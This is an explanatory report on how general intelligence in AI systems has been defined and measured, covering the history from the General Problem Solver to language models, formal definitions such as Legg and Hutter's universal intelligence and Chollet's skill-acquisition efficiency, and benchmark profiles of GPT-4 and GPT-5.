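# General Intelligence, Narrow Pattern-Finding and Judgment in AI Systems

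## Narrow and general AI: origins and basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. A narrow system does one bounded kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, or the capacity to acquire it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that has general intelligence at roughly human level or above. For most of the field's history, only narrow systems existed, so the two were easy to tell apart. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify. A single model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a poem, but fail at a task that looks easier. People disagree about whether this skill amounts to intelligence and whether judgment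 or wisdom comes with it.

### How current systems work

Most AI systems in use today contain a model, which is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The model in a spam filter takes in an email and outputs the probability that it is junk. A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set through training. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the correct one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times, so nobody has to write down what spam looks like. This report uses "pattern-finding" to mean learning statistical regularities from data and using them to produce outputs. Generalisation is good performance on cases that differ from those in the training data, such as next year's spam.

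A large language model is a very large model of this sort. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It produces an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. This later training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning also suits games, where a win or a loss supplies the score.

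Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, a 2025 Science News article, likened benchmarks to student exams. As with exams, a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the questions have leaked, which for a model means they were in its training data.

Users seldom deal with a bare model. They usually reach it through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a 2026 essay on the blog joiningdots, illustrates the difference by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question that language models often got wrong for about two years. They made this mistake because they process text as tokens and have no direct access to the letters. A harness can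 pass the question to a short piece of code, which counts correctly every time. The essay credits the improvement entirely to harnesses, which is probably too strong, since newer models can also spell a word out letter by letter before they answer. Still, some of the credit for a system's performance may belong to the harness, so it should be clear whether a claim about "the AI" concerns the model or the software around it.

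### From the General Problem Solver to expert systems

People wanted to build a general system before any of this technology existed. In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS). According to *GPS*, a chapter in the textbook *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming*, they aimed to create one program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it.

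*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes in detail how one version worked. The user supplies a starting object and a target object, such as two formulas in logic, and asks the program to transform the first into the second. The program compares them and finds a difference. It then consults a table that links each kind of difference to operators (permitted moves) likely to reduce it, and tries one. If the operator cannot be applied to the object as it stands, the program sets a subgoal of changing the object so that it can. That subgoal may need subgoals of its own, so the program builds a tree of goals until some branch reaches the target.

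The core of the program dealt with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. Everything specific to one kind of problem, including logic, was in a separate part called the "task environment". The version that Newell documented had two complete environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a party must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment 2,100 and the puzzle environment 900.

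The general method had a small reach because a person had to work out the relevant objects, operators and differences for each new kind of problem and program them in. One could argue that much of the intelligence lay in this "suitable description". By 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott was mocking the name. In a passage reproduced in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he complained that it had caused needless excitement and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

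GPS was unusually ambitious. Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that most of the major early programs showed that a machine could do a single well-defined task that was hard for people, such as proving theorems, playing checkers or balancing an assembly line. The same programs could do none of the supposedly trivial things that make up common sense. Newell called this the issue of power versus generality. From the mid-1960s, researchers moved toward generality and studied toy problems, such as how a monkey might get at some bananas, hoping to learn how everyday reasoning works. That movement had ended by 1975.

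The approach that replaced it was narrower than ever, and more useful. Some researchers had come to believe that the essence of intelligence was large amounts of specific knowledge, and they built expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defined these as programs that "apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described the "knowledge engineer", who acquired this knowledge from human specialists, represented it and put it to use. It also pointed to systems that had reached expert level in scientific and medical inference. MYCIN, a well-known example from Stanford, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, but it could not help with an unrelated problem such as a broken leg. By 1986, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik were warning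 that the excitement around expert systems had produced unrealistic expectations.

All of these programs ran on rules and symbols that people had written. Newell recounted that, by about 1965, the engineers who worked on pattern-finding had separated almost completely from the people who called their work AI. These engineers built machines to recognise letters, speech and images, often with networks that learned. The AI researchers considered recognition intellectually shallow compared with theorem-proving, and at a conference in 1971 they decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition. The systems that now raise the question of general intelligence are learning networks, and they descend largely from that pattern-recognition work.

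### Deep Blue, AlphaFold and the word "AGI"

Work on powerful single-task programs had never stopped. Newell noted that the successful chess programs of the mid-1970s examined a million positions per move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, took the same approach much further. It could examine about 200 million positions per second on special-purpose chips, and it rated them with a formula that its engineers had refined with the help of grandmasters. Deep Blue became the standard example of a narrow system because it played chess, long considered a test of intellect, better than any person alive but could not play checkers.

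In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "strong AI". The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd word for Deep Blue, and philosophers had already given "strong AI" a different meaning. "General" also recalled psychology's general factor, the single statistical dimension behind much of the variation in people's test scores.

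Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. Science News dates the term to the mid-20th century, which fits the goal of building general machine intelligence better than it fits the phrase. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His definition already mixes an ability (reasoning with general knowledge) with a range of uses.

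In its early years, the term AGI could be vague and still indicate the right direction, because every existing system was far from meeting any definition of it. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, wrote in 2026 that "general" was meant to contrast with the systems of the day, each of which did one thing, such as recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud or filtering spam.

Learning from data did not by itself make systems less narrow. Two standard examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory. In 2020, its second version came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins in an international blind test. AlphaFold generalises well, in that it gives good predictions for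 proteins whose structure nobody had measured, but all the new cases are proteins. Generalisation is therefore different from generality, because a system can generalise well within its domain and have no competence outside it.

In Toner's view, ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted neither label. It was "general" in a way that no earlier AI system had been. A user could ask for a recipe, a translation or a sonnet without anyone writing a new task environment, so it was not narrow in the sense of being built for one task. But it was well below human level in most respects, so it was not AGI either, if that term means human-level ability across the board.

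### Uses, abilities and minds

Much of the confusion since then comes from using the same terms for three separate properties: being general purpose, being generally intelligent, and having a mind.

A technology is general purpose if people can put it to many uses. The idea comes from economics. As joiningdots recounts, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg wrote in 1995 of "general purpose technologies", such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread through many industries and led to further inventions in each. A technology can be as widely useful as electricity without having any intelligence.

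European law uses the word in a similar way. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, as joiningdots summarises it, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Obligations for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act treats the models separately from the systems that companies build on them. The definition does not require a model to learn as people do, understand what it produces or match a human being. A model that could not learn new skills could meet it if it already performed enough different tasks well. Legislators could therefore regulate general-purpose models without deciding what AGI is or whether it exists. But "significant" and "competently" are vague, which leaves room for argument about which models qualify.

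General intelligence is an ability of the system itself. A system that has it can usually be put to many uses, but it may be given only one. If a company had a system that could learn any job a person can learn, and permanently restricted it to sorting parcels, the system would be no less intelligent. This ability also comes in degrees. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, because every system, human or machine, is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

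In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to name the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things. A "weak" AI would only be a useful tool for studying the mind. Searle named the strong thesis in order to attack it. In his view, a machine's abilities do not settle whether it has a mind, because it might behave exactly like someone who understands and still understand nothing. Having a mind does not require human-level intelligence either, since a mouse presumably has one. Kurzweil later used "strong AI" for systems of great ability, and some readers have confused the two meanings ever since.

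These distinctions help explain the current dispute over whether AGI has arrived. The strongest systems of late 2026 are general-purpose models inside harnesses. They write, translate, tutor and program, and can turn a request into a finished draft of an analysis or a piece of software without a person specifying each step. Their ability is still uneven. Toner places them inside a "fuzzy cloud" of things people have meant by AGI, because they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She points to serious people who announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Some of them may agree about everything the systems can do but mean different things by AGI, a disagreement that no test result could settle. One person means a capable model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without human help,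 and a third a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included.

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, testing would still be a problem. Researchers have mostly tested models on separate problems with known answers, as Science News observed in 2025, whereas people often have to work out what the problem is, whether it can be solved, and when to give up. Skill at solving set problems may or may not bring skill at this less defined work. Three questions follow. What is generality, and how can it be measured? Can a system be highly capable and still lack intuition (fast verdicts without explicit reasoning), judgment (deciding what matters in a case that no rule settles), values (ends it reliably pursues) or wisdom (handling problems that analysis cannot solve well)? If so, are there decisions it could still make as well as a wise person would?

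## General intelligence: the competing definitions

Definitions of general intelligence differ mainly on ability and scope, according to Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Some definitions count only what a system can already do, while others count what it can learn to do. A bright eighteen-year-old cannot practise law but could learn to, so law counts towards her general intelligence only under the second kind of definition. The scope may be all tasks, important tasks, tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do.

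### Legg and Hutter: reward in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most mathematical definition. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then makes each part of that idea exact.

In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game or a maze. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it gets a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but an environment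 can give reward for winning at chess, solving a puzzle or anything else.

An agent's intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
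- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay more than 1 in total reward. This cap keeps the totals finite.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine.
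- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards. Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is the best. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Under these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

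Narrow systems score low on this measure. Deep Blue would earn a lot of reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue would earn little anywhere else, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learning program that records which actions have earned reward, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

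One drawback is that nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K, which is incomputable: no program can work out the length of the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter accepted this, but argued that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. They can only ever check for some regularities, but that doesn't make the definition worse. Still, Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward".

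The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. The length of a program depends on the machine it runs on. Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of this choice, because any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translator program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every environment. But K appears in an exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could design a universal machine on which a single bit describes chess. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would do very well. Legg and Hutter could answer that they claim the constant is small only for "reasonable" machines, and that this isn't one. That seems fair, but nothing in the formula determines which machines are reasonable. The definition therefore still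 depends on a human judgment about what is simple, although they wanted to keep it free of human bias.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If simple hypotheses are not more likely to be true, an agent could have a high Υ and still do badly in its actual environment.

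### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, rather than skill itself. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the data and practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from what it has already met). If two systems reach the same skill, the more intelligent one needed less built-in knowledge or less practice, or handled less familiar cases.

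Suppose three systems all get full marks on a test of multiplying three-digit numbers. One is a file containing all 810,000 possible products, another is a calculator, and the third is a pupil who knows her times tables up to nine and has seen twenty worked examples of long multiplication. Their skill on the test is identical, but only the pupil has shown any intelligence in Chollet's sense. The file already contained every answer on the test, so it didn't have to generalise. It has no answers for four-digit numbers, while the pupil can apply the same method to them. The calculator can also multiply four-digit numbers, but only because an engineer worked out the method and built it in. It couldn't learn to count the days between two dates from twenty examples. In Chollet's view, the developers supplied the skill of both the file and the calculator, through data in the first case and built-in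 knowledge in the second.

This definition rules out an easy route to high scores, but it is hard to apply to a language model because it is often unclear how closely a question resembles something in the training data. Chollet responded with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles intended to be unfamiliar to the systems that attempt them. The definition also requires someone to choose the scope of tasks. Chollet chose a human-like scope and conceded that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

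### Levels of AGI: performance against generality

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition meant for rating actual systems. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as a grid. One axis has six levels of performance: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The other separates narrow systems from general ones. A competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an expert one matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a virtuoso one matches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone.

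The grid rates only what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. The proposal classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. It classed ChatGPT and a handful of other language models as "emerging AGI", meaning they were equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that no deployed system had reached competent AGI when Morris and colleagues wrote. The language model ratings are now out of date, since later models do many of the same tasks far better.

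The advantage of the grid is that it rates performance and generality separately, so a system can score high on one and low on the other. But Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must manage to count as general, or how to measure the human skill levels. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, just as performance does. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, could learn chess, shogi and Go with the same method, which makes it more general than Deep Blue and far less general than ChatGPT. The grid has only two columns, so AlphaZero must be classed as either narrow or general. The rows, which rate performance, have a similar problem. If a model programs at an expert level but fails at puzzles that a child can do, a single level for the whole model hides that gap, which is what a user most needs to know about.

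### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, argued that current language models already qualify as AGI. They did not offer a strict definition. They began with a common informal one, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refined it by looking at cases such as Einstein, a pocket calculator and an imagined alien. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California San Diego, sets out much of their reasoning. It runs as follows:

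1. People have general intelligence. Some theorists think that nobody has it, but the authors set this view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth and depth. A system has it if it performs well, and not just superficially, in domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. It does not have to be perfect or master every field, since no person does, and it does not have to work the way a brain works.
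3. We infer general intelligence in other people from their behaviour. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding. We rely on conversation and problem-solving, and the evidence accumulates without any single test being decisive. In fairness, we should use the same method for machines.
4. Current language models show the relevant behaviour. They can hold a conversation, reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. Models have not made revolutionary scientific breakthroughs on their own, in the authors' view, but hardly any people have either.

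The conclusion is that, insofar as individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

The argument depends on applying the same standard to people and models. Anyone who accepts that people are generally intelligent but rejects the argument has to name something that the models' behaviour lacks or explain why the same behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine, and critics have tried both.

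### The look-up table and the evidence of behaviour

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the starting definition in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task that someone can do through a keyboard. The table would pair every possible typed conversation with a good next reply, then find and print the right entry when asked a question. Nobody would call the table intelligent, although the people who filled it in might be. So a system could do almost every typed task that a person can do and have no intelligence at all.

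A common reply is that nobody could build the table. A 100-character message written with an alphabet of 30 characters can take more than 10¹⁴⁷ forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because his example concerns what intelligence is, not what engineers can build. He is right that the example defeats the definition, because if an unintelligent thing could pass the test, intelligence cannot consist of passing it.

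But Chen and colleagues also treat behaviour as evidence, and for that purpose the size of the table matters. When a real machine gives good answers to an enormous range of questions, we can be sure that it isn't using a complete table and must produce at least some answers in a more compact way. Maudlin accepts that this leaves open how small an unintelligent system with good outputs can be. He thinks language models settle this question because he considers them to be such systems. But whether they are unintelligent is the point in dispute, so he needs a separate reason to discount their behaviour.

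Maudlin says that it is not bias to consider a system's origins when judging whether it is intelligent. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but she would be wrong to go on trusting a glance if she learned that many people had spent a lot of time making convincing fakes. Similarly, we take a person's answers as a sign of intelligence because we know that a human brain produced them, and we would think again if we found out that he was reading them from a phone. Language models did not grow up or go to school, and engineers built them to produce human-like text. Maudlin would more readily credit an alien with intelligence, even one made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

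This is a good reason for caution, though probably not for his confident "no". Background facts can weaken behavioural evidence, but how much depends on what happens inside the model. The model is like the man with the phone if it retrieves a stored proof, but much less so if it works out a proof that nobody had written down, whatever the model's origins.

Vannacci (2026) made a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, an April letter to Nature. He argued that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that we can explain language models as statistical systems optimised to predict tokens. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that this known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour. The title of another letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, states a similar objection.

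Vannacci's standard seems impossible to meet. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything people do in terms of neurons, but people would still be intelligent. Token prediction also explains little about a model. It describes the training task and the form of the output, but not why the model solves one problem and fails at another. Developers can build a model without knowing how it works. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, admits in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful".

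### Bodies, goals and speed of learning

Other critics say the authors change their definition when it becomes inconvenient. The authors first define general intelligence in terms of almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when critics say it requires a body, they call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, replies that the authors themselves defined general intelligence by reference to humans, and that controlling a body is arguably one of the cognitive tasks humans do. He says the alien might be intelligent but would not have human-like general intelligence by the authors' own definition.

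A similar dispute concerns autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted as people do. Even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, finds this argument much too quick. He argues it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in novel situations and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle might then be intelligent without being generally intelligent, whereas Chen and colleagues set out to prove that language models have general intelligence. Conner adds that Hawking is a poor example of a disembodied mind, since he had a body and plenty of goals of his own.

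Limiting the definition to cognitive tasks that involve neither movement nor choosing one's own goals would remove the inconsistency. Current models come much closer to meeting this narrower definition. But meeting it would mean less than "human-level intelligence" suggests, because much of a capable colleague's value lies in noticing what needs doing before anyone asks.

The Nature paper directly conflicts with Chollet over learning speed. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. The paper replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. Chollet could agree and say that this is why skill is the wrong measure, because the faster learner showed more intelligence in reaching the same level. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*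 (2026) wanted the comparison to include energy and space. He suggested that ignoring them is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path to a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. These objections do not refute the Nature argument on its own terms, since it concerns what models can do. They do show that its conclusion depends on judging intelligence by performance rather than learning, a choice that evidence about performance cannot justify.

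### The view that no intelligence is general

The blog post *Turing cycles* suggests that the question in the Nature headline has no single answer, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities". The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but being so changeable makes them bad at long-term planning.

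Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, develop this view at length. They think that people define generality by what humans can do, which makes the finding that humans are general circular. Evolution made us good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and we do not notice what we are bad at. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. A program on an ordinary computer can play far better than he does, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is only less bad than the rest of us.

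LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about this publicly in December 2025. Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence is performance across all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and people have little hope of achieving it. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean a capacity to learn. He argued that a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable, much as a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can run any program. In this sense, he wrote, brains are "extremely general".

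Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, it can learn only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A simple calculation supports them. A set of 100 switches, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no answer to each pattern requires about 10³⁰ answers. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), far too few to store them. Kenny Easwaran, in another comment on Daily Nous, raises a further difficulty for the comparison with Turing machines. A universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, and a system that takes far longer to respond well may be less intelligent for that reason.

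The calculation proves less than it appears to, because nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers, which a system could learn only by memorising them and which nobody has any reason to learn. If general intelligence has to include them, nothing finite can have it. Hassabis makes the more useful point that people have learned to do mathematics, fly aircraft and play chess, although evolution prepared them for none of these. LeCun and his co-authors do not deny this. They credit humans with an "incredible ability to adapt" and object only to calling it general. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general", and the substantive disagreement is over whether AI developers should aim for one system that does everything.

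Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find fault with each of the main definitions of general intelligence. They argue that Legg and Hutter's is infeasible because no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. This criticism isn't fatal, because the formula scores agents on a scale and doesn't set a pass mark. Goldfeder and colleagues judge Morris and colleagues' definition infeasible for similar reasons. They consider Chollet's inconsistent because it describes human-like intelligence as both general and limited. They find definitions based on performance hard to measure because the list of tasks never ends.

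They also argue that specialized systems will usually outperform general ones. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a method does well by fitting the problems it faces. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. They predict that an AI that both folds laundry and predicts protein structures will not match AlphaFold at protein structures unless it contains something like a specialist. The theorem does not prove that specialists will usually do better, because real problems share a lot of structure that one method can exploit across many fields. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can also improve performance when the tasks have enough in common.

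They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure this by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They say their definition is close to Chollet's, but they drop the word "general" and reject his advice to compare machines with human intelligence.

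SAI improves on AGI in one respect, since it does not treat the human range of abilities as the limit of what is worth having. It is less clear that SAI meets its proponents' own standards. A system that can learn to beat people at any human task would be extremely general in the ordinary sense. Testers checking for this ability would still have to choose a sample from an endless list of tasks. SAI's proponents also leave open what makes a task useful, which determines which non-human tasks count.

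### Four test cases

The table below applies the five approaches to four systems. One of these is Maudlin's look-up table, which contains good replies for every possible typed conversation.

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Look-up table | Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | Very low | As high as that of an agent that gave the same replies | Very low, like Deep Blue's | Probably much higher than AlphaFold's, but nobody can calculate it |
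| Chollet's efficiency | None, since it cannot learn | None, since someone supplied every answer | Low outside proteins, since it learns no new kinds of task | Depends on how it does when its training data is no help |
| Levels of AGI | No AI, narrow | General, at whatever level its replies reach | Superhuman, narrow | General; "emerging" in the 2023 ratings |
| Inference from behaviour | No, for lack of breadth | Yes, if only behaviour counts | No, for lack of breadth | Yes |
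| SAI | No | Seems to learn typed tasks instantly | No, though it is the kind of specialist that SAI's proponents want | No, since it cannot learn to beat people at every task |

All five definitions agree about the calculator and AlphaFold, but they differ on the look-up table because most of them don't account for where a system's answers come from. Legg and Hutter's formula defines an agent as a rule that leads from a history to an action, and a table is one way of writing down such a rule. SAI has a similar weakness. Its stated measure is speed of learning, with no deduction for what a system knew at the start, so a table that already contained a fast learner's replies would look like a fast learner. Chollet's definition avoids this because it counts the stored replies as prior knowledge.

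Whether the language model counts as generally intelligent depends less on its score than on which other explanations for the score must be ruled out. Chen and colleagues can accept an olympiad medal as evidence without further checks. Chollet would first want to know how many similar problems the model had seen, and how many examples it would need to learn a kind of mathematics absent from its training data.

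## Tests of generality

Researchers test for general intelligence in two main ways. They can measure a system's abilities one at a time and compare the profile with a person's, which suits definitions based on what a system can already do. Or they can give the system problems unlike any it has seen, which suits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill.

### A profile of human abilities

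*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built this model with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits, at the bottom.

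Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and gave each one 10% of the total, because they wanted to reward breadth. They left out physical skills and specialist know-how. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
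| Working memory (holding and changing information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (learning new things and keeping them) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling things fluently, without inventing facts) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 improved most on GPT-4 in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It did no better at retrieving knowledge accurately or quickly, and it still scored zero for storing memories. A new colleague who learns on Monday how a client likes her reports will still know on Friday, but a language model's parameters do not change while people use it, so it starts the next conversation without that knowledge unless other software has saved a note.

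These figures describe the models of 2023 and 2025. Testers can score newer models themselves because Hendrycks and colleagues specified kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes the test harder to leak, but testers who choose different questions may get different totals.

### How to average a profile

The total also depends on how the ten areas are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues used the ordinary average, in which a strong area can make up for a weak one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however much it knows. Fourati's alternative starts from the generalised mean:

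M(p) = (average of sᵖ over all areas)^(1/p)

Here s is the system's score in an area, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. The coherence score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

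Suppose a test covers only two abilities. One system scores 60 and 60, and another scores 100 and 20. The first gets 60 under every rule. The second gets:

- 60 by the ordinary average, (100 + 20) ÷ 2
- 45 by the geometric mean, the square root of 100 × 20
- 33 by the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/20)
- about 45 by Fourati's coherence score

By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (one point higher than the total above) to 24%. Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 everywhere else. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its coherence score would be about 55%.

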